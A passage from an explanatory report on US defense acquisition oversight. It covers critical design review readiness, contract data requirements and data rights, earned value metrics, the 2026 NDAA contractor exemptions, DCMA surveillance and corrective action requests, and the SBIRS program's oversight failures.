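The error can also make a program look more complete than it is. If planners forget 2,500 cable and bracket drawings and expect only 7,500 in total, the same 6,500 drawings make up 87 percent. GAO measured the AIM-9X and the F-22 in hindsight, against the number of drawings each eventually needed. Reviewers at a CDR have only the forecast, so they should ask for both numbers behind the percentage and for the history of the expected total. If that total is still growing, it suggests that the contractor does not yet understand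 the design.

GAO recommended that DoD make 90 percent a condition for leaving the design phase. In May 2003 DoD added a design readiness review to its acquisition policy, and GAO counted the recommendation as implemented. DoD's current guidebook is looser, with a general rule of 75 to 90 percent, and 100 percent for critical safety items. Under the guidebook, programs that modify an existing weapon should count only new and revised drawings. Otherwise, a modified fighter could reach a high percentage mostly with drawings from the original.

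A high score is limited evidence that a design is ready. A drawing of a bracket counts as much as a drawing of a wing joint, so DoD also wants reviewers to consider how complex and important the missing drawings are. A complete drawing can also be wrong. Warwick reported that the Army's Comanche helicopter program delayed its design review, which gave it time to reach 90 percent. By then the expected time to a first usable capability had grown from 9 years to 21. GAO has since found lower cost growth in programs that met the 90 percent mark, but programs with easier technology are also likely to finish their drawings sooner, which could explain some of the difference.

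### When a review goes wrong

The Army's contract for the Javelin antitank missile scheduled the CDR for nine months after the award. The design was not ready by then. Program officials conceded to the Department of Defense (DoD) Inspector General that they held the review anyway because the contract gave a date. Attendees had no chance to study detailed drawings beforehand, and later tests showed that major components needed redesign. Under DoD's rule, reviews are "event driven", meaning that a review starts when the design meets the entry criteria, and the program office changes the date in its plan if necessary.

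Program offices may find that rule hard to follow, because a missed date is obvious even to people who lack the expertise to recognize an immature design. Joint STARS held its CDR 38 months after contract award instead of the planned 19, and the design still was not ready. The auditors thought the program went ahead partly to appear to be making progress. One company that GAO studied responded to this pressure by moving the whole project's end date when a major milestone slipped, so that the team did not have to rush later work to make up the time.

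Some programs pass a review with a long list of unfinished actions. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, finished its CDR in December 1986 with 23 actions open and only 70 percent of its detailed drawings available for the review. The program office proposed withholding $4.5 million until the contractor closed the actions. After the contractor objected, the office cut the sum to $500,000, which it later paid while actions were still open. Under the Joint STARS contract, the review counted as successful once the two sides had agreed on a schedule for the remaining work. The contractor received $450,000 of a possible $750,000 award fee, although the contracting officer had recommended paying none.

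Under the current guidebook, such a review is not complete, because the chair should close it only after all the actions are closed. Under MIL-STD-1521B, the government could approve a review, disapprove it, or give *contingent approval*, which meant that the review would count as complete only once the contractor had resolved the actions. Contingent approval probably works best when some of the contractor's payment depends on closing the actions. On an upgrade to the AWACS radar aircraft, the program office held back $851,922 until the contractor had closed every action. The inspector general recommended putting such terms in every development contract, with a separate sum for each open action.

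A design sometimes changes after it passes its PDR. Suppose tests show that the missile's engine burns 88 kilograms of fuel an hour instead of 80. The flight now uses all 110 kilograms of fuel, including the reserve. Restoring the 10 percent reserve raises the total to 121 kilograms, or about 151 liters, but the tank holds 140. A larger tank adds weight and may not fit the airframe, so several entries in the allocated baseline are now wrong.

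DoD's remedy is a *delta-PDR*, a second review that covers what has changed. Engineers would review the engine, the tank and the airframe again, and could skip the guidance software if its requirements had not changed. But the guidebook says only that a program's plan "may" include a delta-PDR after contract award if the allocated baseline has changed significantly. A program manager who does not want one has some room to call a change minor. The Javelin program had no plans to review its redesigned components. After Milestone B, though, the manager must still report significant changes to the decision authority.

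A contractor may also use the meeting to show its design at its best. The inspector general found that the CDR conferences it audited were mostly briefings on the state of the design. More than 100 people attended, most contributed nothing, and the auditors found no case of a participant challenging the design. The V-22 program office accepted its contractor's design mainly on the basis of such a briefing and later paid for more design studies to resolve the ambiguities. Small working groups took up the hard technical questions after the conference, when the government had already lost much of its bargaining power.

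The auditors wanted to reverse the order, so that working groups met first and reviewers received the data and their instructions well before the conference. Under DoD's 2020 instruction, program managers should also, where practicable, use the program's controlled digital models and data at each review instead of material prepared for the meeting. An engineer who has had the missile's engine data and tank drawing for two weeks can check the fuel calculation before anyone presents it.

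## Contract data: what the contractor must hand over, and what the government may do with it

An engineer can study the missile's engine data before a review only if someone has ordered that data in the contract. A contractor has to deliver only the *data items* that the contract lists, not every drawing and test result it produces. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition and Management of Contractor-Prepared Data* (2025) sets the rules for ordering them. This manual took effect on November 21, 2025, and replaced one from 1993.

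### From a task to a deliverable

A data requirement becomes binding through three documents:

- The *statement of work* gives the contractor a task, such as running the missile's engine for 200 hours and measuring how much fuel it burns.
- A *data item description* (DID) sets the content and format of one kind of document, such as a test report.
- The *contract data requirements list* (CDRL) orders a particular document. Each entry goes on DD Form 1423, which cites the task and the description and names the recipients and the due date.

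The CDRL makes delivery a contractual obligation, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Contract Data Requirements List (CDRL) DD Form 1423*. Without an entry for the report, the contractor must still run the test but does not have to hand over the results. Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data*, a law firm's account of the new manual, explains that many contracting officers believed the standard clauses on data rights also required delivery. Those clauses cover only what the government may do with data once it has them.

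DoD keeps a database of approved descriptions, so "test report" means much the same thing from one contract to the next. A program may delete parts of a standard description but may not add to it. A program that needs more has to write a new description.

The program's data manager should start collecting data requests from engineers, testers, maintainers and cost analysts at least six months before inviting bids. Anyone who asks for an item should be able to explain why the program needs it, which task produces it, and why the government must approve it instead of just reading it. In some programs, the author of each proposed entry must also defend it before a review board.

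Bidders then estimate a price for each item. Under the instructions in the Department of Defense's *Contract Data Requirements List* (2024), that price covers only the extra cost of supplying the data. If the contractor would write the engine report for its own use anyway, the government pays for little more than copying and delivery. If the government wants more detail or a special format, it pays for that work too. The price does not include payment for rights in the data.

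### One entry: a test report due before the critical design review

Suppose the Air Force wants the engine test report in time for the missile's critical design review (CDR). The main blocks of the form might read as follows:

| Block | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Authority | Number of the test report DID | Sets the content and format |
| 5. Contract reference | Paragraph of the statement of work | Identifies the engine test |
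| 6. Requiring office | Propulsion engineers | They recommend accepting or rejecting the report |
| 7. Inspection and acceptance | DD | The government does both at its own office, not at the plant |
| 8. Approval code | A | The contractor needs written approval of a draft before it distributes the final report |
| 10. Frequency | OTIME | One report |
| 12. First submission | 75DATC | The final report is due 75 days after the test ends |
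| 14. Distribution | Propulsion engineers, chief tester, DCMA | They receive the draft and the final report |
| 16. Remarks | Draft 30 days after the test; government reply within 30 days; final report 15 days after approval, and at least 14 days before the CDR | Sets the steps in between |

Block 9 holds a letter code that sets who else may receive the report. Code A would allow public release, so this program would use a different code.

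The three steps take up to 75 days, and reviewers need the report 14 days before the CDR, so the engine test has to end at least 89 days before the CDR. If the deadline depended on the test alone, a test that ended 60 days before the CDR could lead to a final report 15 days after it. The remark in Block 16 rules that out. If the test runs late, the program office must either move the review or hold it without the report.

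The Department of Defense prefers to tie deadlines to events, because the program office then has less need to change the contract when a date slips. The review times bind both sides, and a program office that cannot answer within 30 days must give notice.

The effect of the approval code depends on the document. It lets the program office send back a poor draft of a test report, but it also stops the contractor from acting on a test plan until the office has approved the plan in writing. A data requirement for a test plan therefore gives the government some approval power as well as insight.

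The propulsion engineers inspect the report against the contract. They can recommend rejecting it if it omits something the description requires, is in the wrong format, or carries a marking that restricts the government's use of the data more than the contractor claimed in its bid. The contracting officer then tells the contractor in writing what is wrong and how to fix it, and may withhold payment. Poor engine performance is not a ground for rejecting the report. If the engine burns 88 kilograms of fuel an hour instead of the required 80, a complete report of that result still meets the data requirement.

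### Access and delivery

*Delivery* means the contractor transfers data into the government's custody. *Access* means officials can look at data in the contractor's own repository, remotely or in person. DoD generally prefers delivery, but a program manager should consider access when it is cheaper or easier and still meets the government's needs, or when the contractor cannot transfer the data.

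Access to a contractor's systems can give officials better insight than delivered copies of data because it lets them see current work. F-35 officials receive static, often outdated copies of data from the contractor's systems, according to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025). When they need current data, they must pay for access to those systems.

But the contractor completely controls access, as the Department of Defense warns, and access lasts only as long as the contract provides. An official who reads a file in March may find a different version in June, or nothing after the contract ends. The procedures for inspecting and rejecting data, and for challenging the contractor's restrictions, also apply only to formal deliveries. Officials who look over unfinished work informally cannot enforce the data requirements.

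*Constructive delivery* is a compromise between the two. The contractor places finished data in a government-controlled section of its own repository, so it cannot add, remove or change anything afterwards. Officials inspect the data and accept or reject them as they would any other delivery. The contractor charges for storage, and the government must move the data before the contract ends or keep paying.

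A program often cannot tell at the start which data it will need. DoD lists four ways to deal with this, in order of preference:

| Method | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Priced option | The bidder quotes a price before award, and the government may buy at that price later | The program must foresee what it might want |
| Escrow | A neutral third party holds the data and releases them after an agreed event, such as the owner going out of business | The government usually pays an annual fee and sees nothing until the event |
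| Deferred ordering | The government orders data during the contract or up to three years after it has accepted all the other items | Covers only data that the contractor generated under the contract |
| Deferred delivery | The contract names the data, and the government puts off delivery for up to two years after that point | The program must name the data in advance |

Priced options are the first choice because bidders quote the prices while they are still competing for the contract. Deferred ordering can be cheap, since the government has already paid for the work and owes only the cost of converting and delivering the data. But officials can only order documents they know about, so a contract can require a *data accession list*, an index of the internal data the contractor produces during the work.

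DoD encourages officials buying software to consider ordering more than the finished program, such as source code and test results. For AI models, the additional materials can include the architecture, the training parameters and records of how developers trained and tested the model.

### Unlimited, government purpose and limited rights

The contractor usually owns the data even after delivery, and the government holds a license. What the license allows depends mainly on who paid to develop the part that the data describe. CustomsMobile's *Rights in Technical Data* (2023), a copy of the standard contract clause, defines unlimited rights as covering any purpose whatsoever. The main categories for noncommercial technical data are:

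| Rights | Who paid for development | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | The government alone | Use, copy and disclose the data for any purpose, and let others do so |
| Government purpose | Both | Use the data freely inside government, and share them outside for government purposes only; these rights generally become unlimited after five years |
| Limited | The contractor alone | Use the data inside government; with a few exceptions, it needs permission to share them outside or have anyone manufacture from them |

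Suppose the government paid to develop the missile's fuel tank, the contractor paid for the engine, and they shared the cost of the airframe. If the contractor has delivered all three sets of drawings, Air Force engineers can study them all at the CDR. The Air Force could also give the airframe drawings to a rival company bidding to make spare airframes, though the rival could not use them for commercial products. The Air Force would need the contractor's permission to give that company the engine drawings.

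Having the data matters more than having broad rights to it when the government only wants to understand a design, since even limited rights let government engineers read a drawing. Broader rights matter when the government wants to show the drawing to an outside specialist or have someone else make or repair the part.

The government gets unlimited rights to two kinds of data, no matter who paid for development. One kind describes a part's size, connections and function, so that another part can replace it. The other is what people need to install, operate and maintain the weapon, or to train others to use it. Congress excluded detailed manufacturing data from the second kind. Officials told GAO that contractors and programs disagree about repair instructions that contain such detail, and GAO has asked Congress to consider clarifying the rule.

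### What missing data cost the F-35

F-35 maintainers lack the technical data to repair significant corrosion without help from contractors. Program officials and maintainers told GAO that there are too few contractors to respond, so repairs take longer. GAO recommended in 2014 that DoD write a long-term plan for the F-35's intellectual property, and the program released one in July 2025.

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that US F-35s could fly at least one of their missions 67 percent of the time in fiscal 2021, but only 44 percent in fiscal 2025. Missing data explain only part of the decline. Spare parts were also short, depots were slow, and some new aircraft arrived unable to fly missions because their software was late.

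The program's recovery plan needs about $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through fiscal 2031. The plan includes some money for data tied to particular maintenance projects, but GAO found that it does not address the long-standing problem of access to technical data. Buying the data now is hard, and officials said in 2023 that high prices and long negotiations had kept many planned repair projects from starting.

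The Army's Stryker armored vehicle gives a clearer idea of the price of lacking data rights. The Army failed to get unlimited rights to data on the basic vehicle, and in 2024 it signed a five-year support contract with the prime contractor, without competition, for about $534 million. That money also buys engineering work, so only some of it is the cost of lacking rights. The Army had done better on an earlier contract to fit the vehicle with a new gun. It had competing bidders for that contract, which it did not have for the basic vehicle, and it gave them credit for offering more data rights. It got a complete data package for the gun and its integration.

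### Earned value: a monthly report on money and progress

Some data items cover cost and progress instead of the design. The most important is the *earned value* report, which contractors on many large development contracts submit monthly. It compares the contractor's completed work with both the plan and the money spent.

Suppose a contract has a total budget of $500 million. By now the contractor should have done work budgeted at $100 million, the *planned value*. It has actually finished work budgeted at $80 million, the *earned value*, and has spent $110 million, the *actual cost*. Then:

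> Cost index = earned value ÷ actual cost = 80 ÷ 110 = 0.73
>
> Schedule index = earned value ÷ planned value = 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80
>
> Projected total = total budget ÷ cost index = 500 ÷ 0.727 = about $688 million

The overrun is $30 million, though an official who compared only spending with the plan would see $10 million. The contractor spent $110 million on work that should have cost $80 million, so each dollar has bought 73 cents' worth of budgeted work. Work budgeted at $420 million remains, and at the same rate it will cost about $578 million, for a total of $688 million. To finish within the original budget, the contractor would have to do the remaining work for $390 million, getting nearly 50 percent more done per dollar than it has so far.

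Projections from the same monthly report vary widely with the assumptions made about the remaining work. If the early trouble was a one-time problem and the rest of the work goes to plan, the total is 110 + 420, or $530 million. Some analysts assume that a late program will also pay to catch up, so they divide the remaining work by the product of the two indexes, which gives a total of about $832 million.

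Earned value is the least certain input, because someone has to decide how much work is finished. If the contractor took credit for $20 million of drawings that engineers later have to redo, the true earned value is $60 million, the cost index is 0.55, and the projected total is about $917 million. DCMA staff check the systems that produce these figures, but a contractor with a sound system can still earn full credit for a tank drawing that is wrong.

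The schedule index can also mislead. It measures work in dollars, so a contractor can keep it high by doing easy tasks early while the task that everything else depends on falls behind. It also rises to 1.0 by the end of any finished project, however late, because by then the contractor has earned the whole budget. Some work, such as program management, earns value as time passes, which can hide delays in the engineering. If such work accounts for $30 million of both the $100 million planned and the $80 million earned, the contractor has earned only $50 million of the $70 million planned for engineering, and the index for that work is 0.71 instead of 0.80.

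A program can also reset its plan. If officials approve a new budget of $700 million and erase the past variances, both indexes start again at 1.0 even though the missile has not improved. Readers of the report should therefore ask for the baseline's history and compare the figures with technical evidence, such as the engine test.

Earned value figures are not technical data, so none of the standard licenses covers them. The contract has to state who outside the government may see them.

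### What the 2026 authorization act removed

Section 1826 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act exempts *nontraditional defense contractors* from much of DoD's financial oversight. A company generally qualifies if it has not worked in the past year under a contract subject to the full Cost Accounting Standards, the federal rules on how contractors assign costs. Forvis Mazars' *2026 NDAA Potentially Historic Changes for NDCs* (2026) cites a George Mason University estimate that more than 90 percent of the defense industrial base qualifies. That is a share of companies, not of spending, and the largest prime contractors almost certainly do not qualify.

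McCarter & English's *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (2026) lists three sets of rules that no longer apply to these companies' products and services, including those they supply as subcontractors:

- They do not have to certify the cost or pricing data behind a negotiated price.
- They do not have to follow the federal cost principles, which determine what costs the government will pay.
- They do not have to meet DoD's standards for six business systems, including accounting, estimating and earned value management.

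DoD can waive the exemption, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Other sections of the act loosen the rules for all contractors. GovWin's *Acquisition Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2026) reports that the contract size at which a company must certify its cost data rises from $2.5 million to $10 million, and the threshold for the full accounting standards from $50 million to $100 million. The second change should also let more companies qualify as nontraditional, because the definition depends on those standards.

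Supporters argue that the old rules kept good companies away. The change will give many firms their first chance to work for DoD without building a separate cost and pricing compliance system, according to JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA*. Under the old rules, a company also risked liability for defective pricing, and sometimes for fraud, if it certified data that were not accurate, current and complete, as a guest explained in Federal News Network's *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules* (2025).

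None of the three exemptions covers technical data, so a program can still use a CDRL to order a drawing or a test report from a nontraditional contractor. It could perhaps negotiate a monthly cost report too, but it would have less reason to trust the figures without a standard for the system that produces them. This matters less on a fixed-price contract, where the company pays for any overrun, although rising costs can still be an early sign that a design has problems.

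Many newer companies work under *other transaction agreements*, which fall outside the usual purchasing regulations. DoD uses them mainly for research and prototypes, and the act expands their use, according to GovWin. The general principles of the new data manual apply to these agreements, but officials should follow its detailed procedures only where that helps the government. The government and the company negotiate what the company will deliver and what rights come with it. For example, a program could ask for live access to test results instead of formal reports. But if the program forgets to ask for something, there may be no standard clause that provides it.

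### How much data to order

The Department of Defense warns program managers against ordering all possible data "just in case". Every item costs money, and companies worried about their intellectual property may refuse to bid. Officials also cannot read everything they already receive. One Stryker contract produced at least 1,274 technical deliverables, and program officials told GAO they were unsure whether anyone had reviewed them all.

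The F/A-18 fighter program copes by having two people check 5 percent of the documents in each delivery and reject the whole delivery if they find an error. They reject about 80 percent of deliveries because of improper markings. Sampling works well when errors are common, but less well when they are rare. If 10 documents in a delivery of 1,000 are faulty, a 5 percent sample has only about a 40 percent chance of including one of them. Reviewers who spend the week on legal markings also have less time to check the engineering.

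The argument against ordering less data is that programs that order too little usually run into problems later. When DoD surveyed more than 200 programs with weapons already in service, half had gaps in data or rights that made it harder to hold competitions or do their own repairs. Most respondents could not overcome the barriers to getting the data or rights they needed.

Ordering less data seems right when officials want it for insight, but riskier when they will need it for repairs. A report provides insight only if someone reads it in time to change a decision, so a short list with a named reader for each item is probably better than a long one. Repair data may be worth the money even if nobody reads it for ten years, and priced options suit it well. Nobody knows at the start which report will contain bad news, so a short list may omit that report. A data accession list and a deferred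 ordering clause are an inexpensive precaution. If engineers become worried about a fuel tank, they can use the list to find what the contractor has written about it and the clause to order the document.

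## Government staff in the plant: how DCMA watches a contractor

A test report contains only what the contractor wrote down, so someone has to watch the test to confirm that technicians run it as the contract requires. That is usually the job of the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which is part of DoD but separate from the military services and their program offices. Its headquarters are at Fort Lee, Virginia, according to HSToday's *Defense Contract Management Agency Showcases New Strategic Plan*. Its staff work from contract management offices around the world, and some have desks inside contractors' plants, such as Lockheed Martin's in Fort Worth.

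The program office decides what to buy and can change the contract. DCMA's engineers, quality specialists and cost monitors check whether the contractor is following the contract. If not, DCMA's *administrative contracting officers* can reduce payments or stop accepting the product. A third organization, the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), audits contractors' costs and accounts. When DCAA finds fault with a contractor's accounting system, a DCMA contracting officer decides how serious a notice to send.

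DCMA also accepts finished goods for the government. In fiscal 2022 its staff signed for more than 440 million items worth over $96 billion, according to DCMA's *INSIGHT 2023* (2023).

### A shrinking staff

DCMA's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2016 Budget Estimates* give the agency's size about a decade ago. Perry (2026), in *INSIGHT 2026*, gives the latest count of contracts, and GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) gives the latest count of staff.

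| | Fiscal 2016 budget | Early fiscal 2023 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 11,639 civilians | 10,902 employees | 9,471 civilians (September 2025) |
| Active contracts | About 348,000 | 229,079 | More than 300,000 (May 2026) |
| Total contract value | $6.8 trillion | $3.7 trillion | Over $11 trillion (May 2026) |

The civilian staff has fallen by nearly a fifth over the period. The workload is harder to track because the contract values swing so widely that DCMA probably changed how it counts them. Taken at face value, the figures give about 21 contracts per employee in early fiscal 2023 and more than 30 now. DCMA's director at the time, Lt. Gen. David Bassett, wrote in 2023 that work on some of the most critical programs was growing while the agency's resources stayed flat or declined. In 2025, DoD froze civilian hiring and offered staff paid leave if they agreed to resign. DoD's civilian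 workforce shrank by about 10 percent that year.

GAO found that DCMA could not fully document its analysis of earlier planned staff cuts. By law, DoD may not plan cuts to its civilian workforce without analyzing their effects on seven areas, including workload, readiness and operational effectiveness. GAO examined 14 DoD organizations with the largest planned reductions in fiscal 2023 through 2025, including DCMA, which had planned to cut 231 full-time positions, or 2.2 percent, in fiscal 2023. DCMA officials told GAO that their analysis had touched on all seven effects, but they could not produce documents for four.

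Only one of the 14 organizations documented all seven, so DCMA was not unusual. Officials at some of the organizations blamed a lack of guidance from the secretary of defense. GAO recommended only that DoD collect lessons from the 2025 cuts, and DoD agreed. The missing documentation means that outsiders cannot check much of DCMA's reasoning about what it would lose with those positions, but it doesn't show that DCMA's inspectors missed defects.

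DCMA measures its performance in financial terms. For fiscal 2022 it reported that it had saved, recovered or avoided $5.82 billion in costs on a budget of $1.4 billion, a return of more than four to one. But $5.32 billion of that was avoided cost, which depends on an estimate of what the government would otherwise have paid. The money saved or recovered came to about $500 million, well below the agency's budget. The $5.82 billion total also covers work such as price analysis, so it is a poor measure of how well staff watch a factory.

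### Choosing what to watch

DCMA has so many contracts per employee that it has to leave most of a contractor's work unwatched. The procedure in DCMA's *Surveillance* (2025), a manual effective June 9, 2025, is largely for deciding what to look at.

Specialists first review the contract and pick out the requirements that could affect cost, schedule or technical performance. They then list the process the contractor uses to meet each one. On the invented cruise missile, the fuel tank drawing requires a leak test, so a specialist would add the contractor's tank testing to the list.

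The specialist then rates that process from 1 to 5 on two scales:

- *Consequence* is how bad a failure would be. A failure that could kill someone scores 5, as does one that would raise costs by 10 percent or more over the program's baseline.
- *Likelihood* depends on the contractor's record, the difficulty of the process and the experience of the people doing it. Layoffs in the past year are one sign of the highest likelihood. If there are no data, the specialist enters a 3.

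DCMA's software converts the two ratings into a score from 1 to 25, giving more weight to consequence. A severe but unlikely failure (consequence 5, likelihood 1) scores 15, a moderate risk, while a trivial but nearly certain one (consequence 1, likelihood 5) scores 11, a low risk. If a leak would seriously degrade the missile and the contractor has just hired new technicians, tank testing might rate 4 on both scales. That gives a score of 21, a high risk.

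Next the specialist writes a *surveillance plan*, which sets out what to check, how often, how thoroughly and in how many hours. DCMA prefers checking the contractor's processes to checking finished products, because process checks can prevent defects instead of finding them afterwards. Specialists still check products, often by sampling. In spring 2025 a DCMA quality specialist stopped faulty aircraft parts from reaching Tinker Air Force Base, which DCMA says saved $254,966.

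DCMA assumes that a full-time employee in the United States has 1,476 working hours a year. If a monthly check takes 15 hours, including preparation and paperwork, it uses 180 hours a year, and eight such checks fill almost all of one person's time. When there are too few people, specialists must stop covering the lower risks first and record the hours of work left undone. Supervisors report these gaps to the agency's leaders, who use them in budget decisions.

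That record is valuable because it shows what nobody checked. However, an overworked specialist could avoid reporting a gap by rating a process as low risk, since low-risk processes need no scheduled checks. DCMA tries to prevent this by requiring a written reason for each rating and a new review of the data at least once a year.

Within 30 days of each check, the specialist should record what was examined, whether it was satisfactory and whether the risk has changed. Under DCMA's 2019 manual, *Surveillance*, specialists reported to the program office every month unless the two agreed otherwise, and immediately if they found anything that might affect cost, schedule or performance. The 2025 manual is looser. Its reporting section sets no interval, and staff "may be required" to report to customers.

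### Watching a design before anyone builds it

While a weapon is being designed, DCMA's engineers mainly watch how the contractor manages the work. A separate engineering volume of DCMA's *Surveillance* (2025) directs them to the contractor's systems for controlling changes, tracing requirements, managing risks and planning tests.

Suppose the missile's engine burns more fuel than planned, and the contractor's own procedure requires its engineers to recheck every affected requirement within 30 days. A DCMA engineer could look for a record of the fuel tank recheck, interview the people responsible and compare their answers with the files. If nobody did the recheck, the contractor has broken its procedure, and DCMA can demand a correction.

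DCMA engineers also check whether the design meets the entry and exit criteria for the preliminary and critical design reviews. This gives the program office a second opinion on readiness from people who do not answer to the program manager.

DCMA engineers normally read every design document that the contract requires the contractor to deliver, rather than a sample. They pay special attention to *engineering change proposals*, in which the contractor asks to alter the agreed design, and *requests for variance*, in which it asks permission to deliver something that departs from that design. They also track the number of variance requests over time, because a rising number can mean that the factory is having trouble making the part as drawn.

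The program's contracting officer can withhold some of this work from DCMA, for example by reserving the review of change proposals. In that case, DCMA's engineer decides, based on risk, whether to examine the process that produces the proposals.

### Four levels of corrective action request

A specialist who finds that the contractor has departed from the contract must issue a *corrective action request* (CAR). Under DCMA's *Addressing Contractor Noncompliances and Corrective Action Requests* (2025), an informal letter of concern may accompany the request but may not replace it. There are four levels:

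| Level | When DCMA uses it | Who receives it | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Minor problem that the contractor fixes promptly | Lowest manager who can fix it | Fix it |
| II | Problem that needs more than a prompt fix, or that affects a critical feature of a safety item | Manager of the department responsible | Send a written plan |
| III | Serious problem, repeated findings, or no answer to a lower request | Top management of the business unit or company | Send a written plan, and possibly accept lower payments |
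| IV | Serious problem, or a Level III request that did not work | Top management of the business unit or company | Send a written plan while DCMA reviews all its remedies, including refusing the product |

The contractor has up to 45 days to send its first plan. The plan must include the root cause, the steps to fix the problem and prevent it from happening again, and dates. It must also state whether the same cause affected other products, including any the government already has.

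Contractors have some reason to report problems themselves, because DCMA generally does not issue a request when a contractor finds a defect, documents it properly and corrects it.

### One defect at every level

Suppose the leak test for the missile's fuel tank must last 30 minutes. In March a DCMA specialist sees a technician stop after 20. The technician repeats the test at once, and the tank passes. The specialist sends the shift supervisor a Level I request, which needs no written plan. If the tank were a safety item and the leak test covered one of its critical features, the specialist would have to start at Level II.

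In April the specialist finds three more short tests and sends a Level II request to the manager of the test department. The manager proposes retraining the technicians. The specialist rejects the plan because it does not explain why supervisors signed the records or deal with tanks that have already left the plant. The manager has 10 business days to revise it.

DCMA must escalate after at most three rejections. A manager who used all the time allowed could delay escalation for about ten weeks (45 days for the first plan and two weeks for each of two revisions), even if DCMA rejected every plan on the day it arrived. Ignoring the request would delay it less, because DCMA escalates if it still has no answer 10 days after the deadline.

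The Level III request goes to the head of the missile business, who has 10 days to send a plan. A DCMA contracting officer issues it after consulting lawyers and the affected customers, and DCMA's director is told beforehand. DCMA's local commander must also discuss with the company's leaders what the government could do under the contract, such as reducing payments.

This time the company installs timers that lock the test bench for 30 minutes. DCMA first *verifies* that the timers are in place and later *validates* that they have ended the short tests. If short tests continue, DCMA can issue a Level IV request, the only level at which it may suspend acceptance of the product. Specialists can still reject an individual faulty tank at any time.

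The route is longer if a subcontractor makes the tank, because the government has no contract with that firm. The specialist at the subcontractor's plant drafts the request and notifies the DCMA office that oversees the prime contractor. That office has five business days to acknowledge the draft and three more to issue the request to the prime. The subcontractor gets only a copy marked as a draft.

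### Withholding payment over a business system

DCMA can also act when the contractor's administration is unreliable, even if nothing is wrong with the weapon. DoD sets standards for six *business systems*: accounting, estimating, purchasing, property management, materials management and earned value. If the estimating system is poor, for example, the government cannot trust the contractor's prices.

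When auditors or specialists find a fault in one of these systems, a DCMA contracting officer decides whether it is a *material weakness*. DoD adopted that term in its January 2025 contract clause, replacing "significant deficiency" from the 2012 clause. If the officer disapproves the system, DCMA issues a Level III request with that decision. Withholding money is a separate step under the contract.

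If the contractor bills $20 million a month and the officer withholds 5 percent, the contractor goes without $1 million a month until it fixes the system. After six months it is short $6 million. Withholding only delays the payment, so the cost to the contractor is losing the use of the money in the meantime. The leaders of a large company will notice the shortfall, though the company can probably bear it for some time.

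Withholding generally does not apply to nontraditional contractors, which are now exempt from these standards, but DCMA can still issue corrective action requests for defects in their products.

### The limits of enforcing a contract

DCMA enforces the contract as written. If the missile contractor follows every procedure and still chooses a poor tank, DCMA's engineer can warn the program office but has no violation to cite. The engineer also cannot tell the contractor to use thicker metal, because the contractor could treat that as a change to the contract and bill the government for it. DCMA's 2019 manual therefore required staff to make clear that a suggested improvement was not an order.

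Access is another limit. Specialists often arrange their visits around the contractor's schedule and may do some checks remotely. A technician who knows someone is watching will probably run the leak test for the full 30 minutes. Comparing the bench's electronic log with the signed test records would give better evidence, if the contract lets DCMA see the log.

The checks also depend on the expertise of the people who make them. Specialists have to judge both whether the contractor follows a process and whether that process can meet the requirement. Someone with little knowledge of the technology can check that a test took 30 minutes but may not realize that 30 minutes is too short to reveal a slow leak.

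### Growing close to the contractor

An inspector who spends years in one plant may come to see problems as the contractor does, which scholars of regulation call *capture*. The inspector relies on the contractor's staff for explanations and access, and has far more contact with them than with colleagues at headquarters. Rotating inspectors often would reduce this risk but would also lose expertise. In May 2026 DCMA celebrated a missile team in Tucson whose members had 255 years of combined experience. That experience makes the team hard to mislead about how a missile factory works, but its members have also had a long time to become friends with the contractor's staff.

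DCMA's rules leave less room for favors. Specialists must record every violation they find in an agency-wide database, so they may not settle it informally. Supervisors review their surveillance plans every year, and the command above each local office reviews that office's records. If a specialist suspects fraud, the case goes to DCMA's fraud lawyers before any request goes to the contractor. When DCMA's own inspector general finds that staff have broken the rules, DCMA requires an analysis of the cause and a plan to correct it.

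Pressure can also come from the program office, which may not want a dispute that delays deliveries. Under DCMA's 2025 rules, customers may comment on a request but may not order DCMA to issue or drop one, and they must take objections up DCMA's own chain of command. This is probably the strongest protection, because the specialist's superiors are not responsible for the weapon's schedule.

Other rules in the same manual make it easier to treat a contractor leniently. Local leaders may decide not to escalate if they are confident that the contractor will fix the problem, although they must record why. Staff should avoid withdrawing requests because withdrawals could hurt DCMA's credibility, which gives a cautious specialist a reason not to issue a doubtful one. A Level III request also takes much more coordination than a Level II. And because contractors do not receive a request for problems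 they report themselves, a friendly inspector could mention a defect and let the contractor report it first.

Outsiders are unlikely to notice any of this, because staff are not allowed to release information about a request to anyone outside the government and the contractor. The annual reviews might not reveal it either, since supervisors mostly examine plans, ratings and hours. A specialist from another plant could test for it more directly by repeating a sample of the checks and comparing the results.

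## What the record shows about insight that worked and insight that failed

An inspector's finding is useful only if it reaches someone who can stop the work and who takes it seriously. Insight can fail because nobody in government gathers the information, because the information doesn't reach the people in charge, or because they receive it and go ahead anyway. Most troubled programs have more than one of these problems. The clearest examples are a satellite system of the 1990s, a Navy bomber canceled in 1991 and a Navy frigate cut back in 2025.

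### Nobody gathers the information: SBIRS

Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) satellites detect missile launches by their heat. The program started in 1996, when DoD ran space programs under a policy called *Total System Performance Responsibility*. Under this policy, the contractor took on much of the work a program office normally does, including defining requirements and deciding which to give up when they conflicted.

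GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) reports that two reviews later blamed the policy for weakening the government's ability to oversee its contractors. One was a review of SBIRS itself, and the other was by a 2003 task force known as the Young Panel.

The contractors were badly placed to settle requirements because a satellite often has many users, and a company cannot easily tell one agency that its request must give way to another's. Program managers kept receiving new requests and had to deal with them without extra money. Meanwhile, the government lost many of its own experts, especially systems engineers, who work out how a change in one part affects the rest. By 2005, officials were telling GAO that program managers often could not see what a contractor's proposal was based on, and that contractors were unlikely to volunteer technical risks.

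The contractor probably knew the most about the state of the work, and few people in government knew enough to question the contractor. Program managers had to compete for funding every year, which gave them an incentive to suppress bad news and avoid activities that might uncover it. Space program managers stayed only two years on average, so their successors usually faced the consequences.

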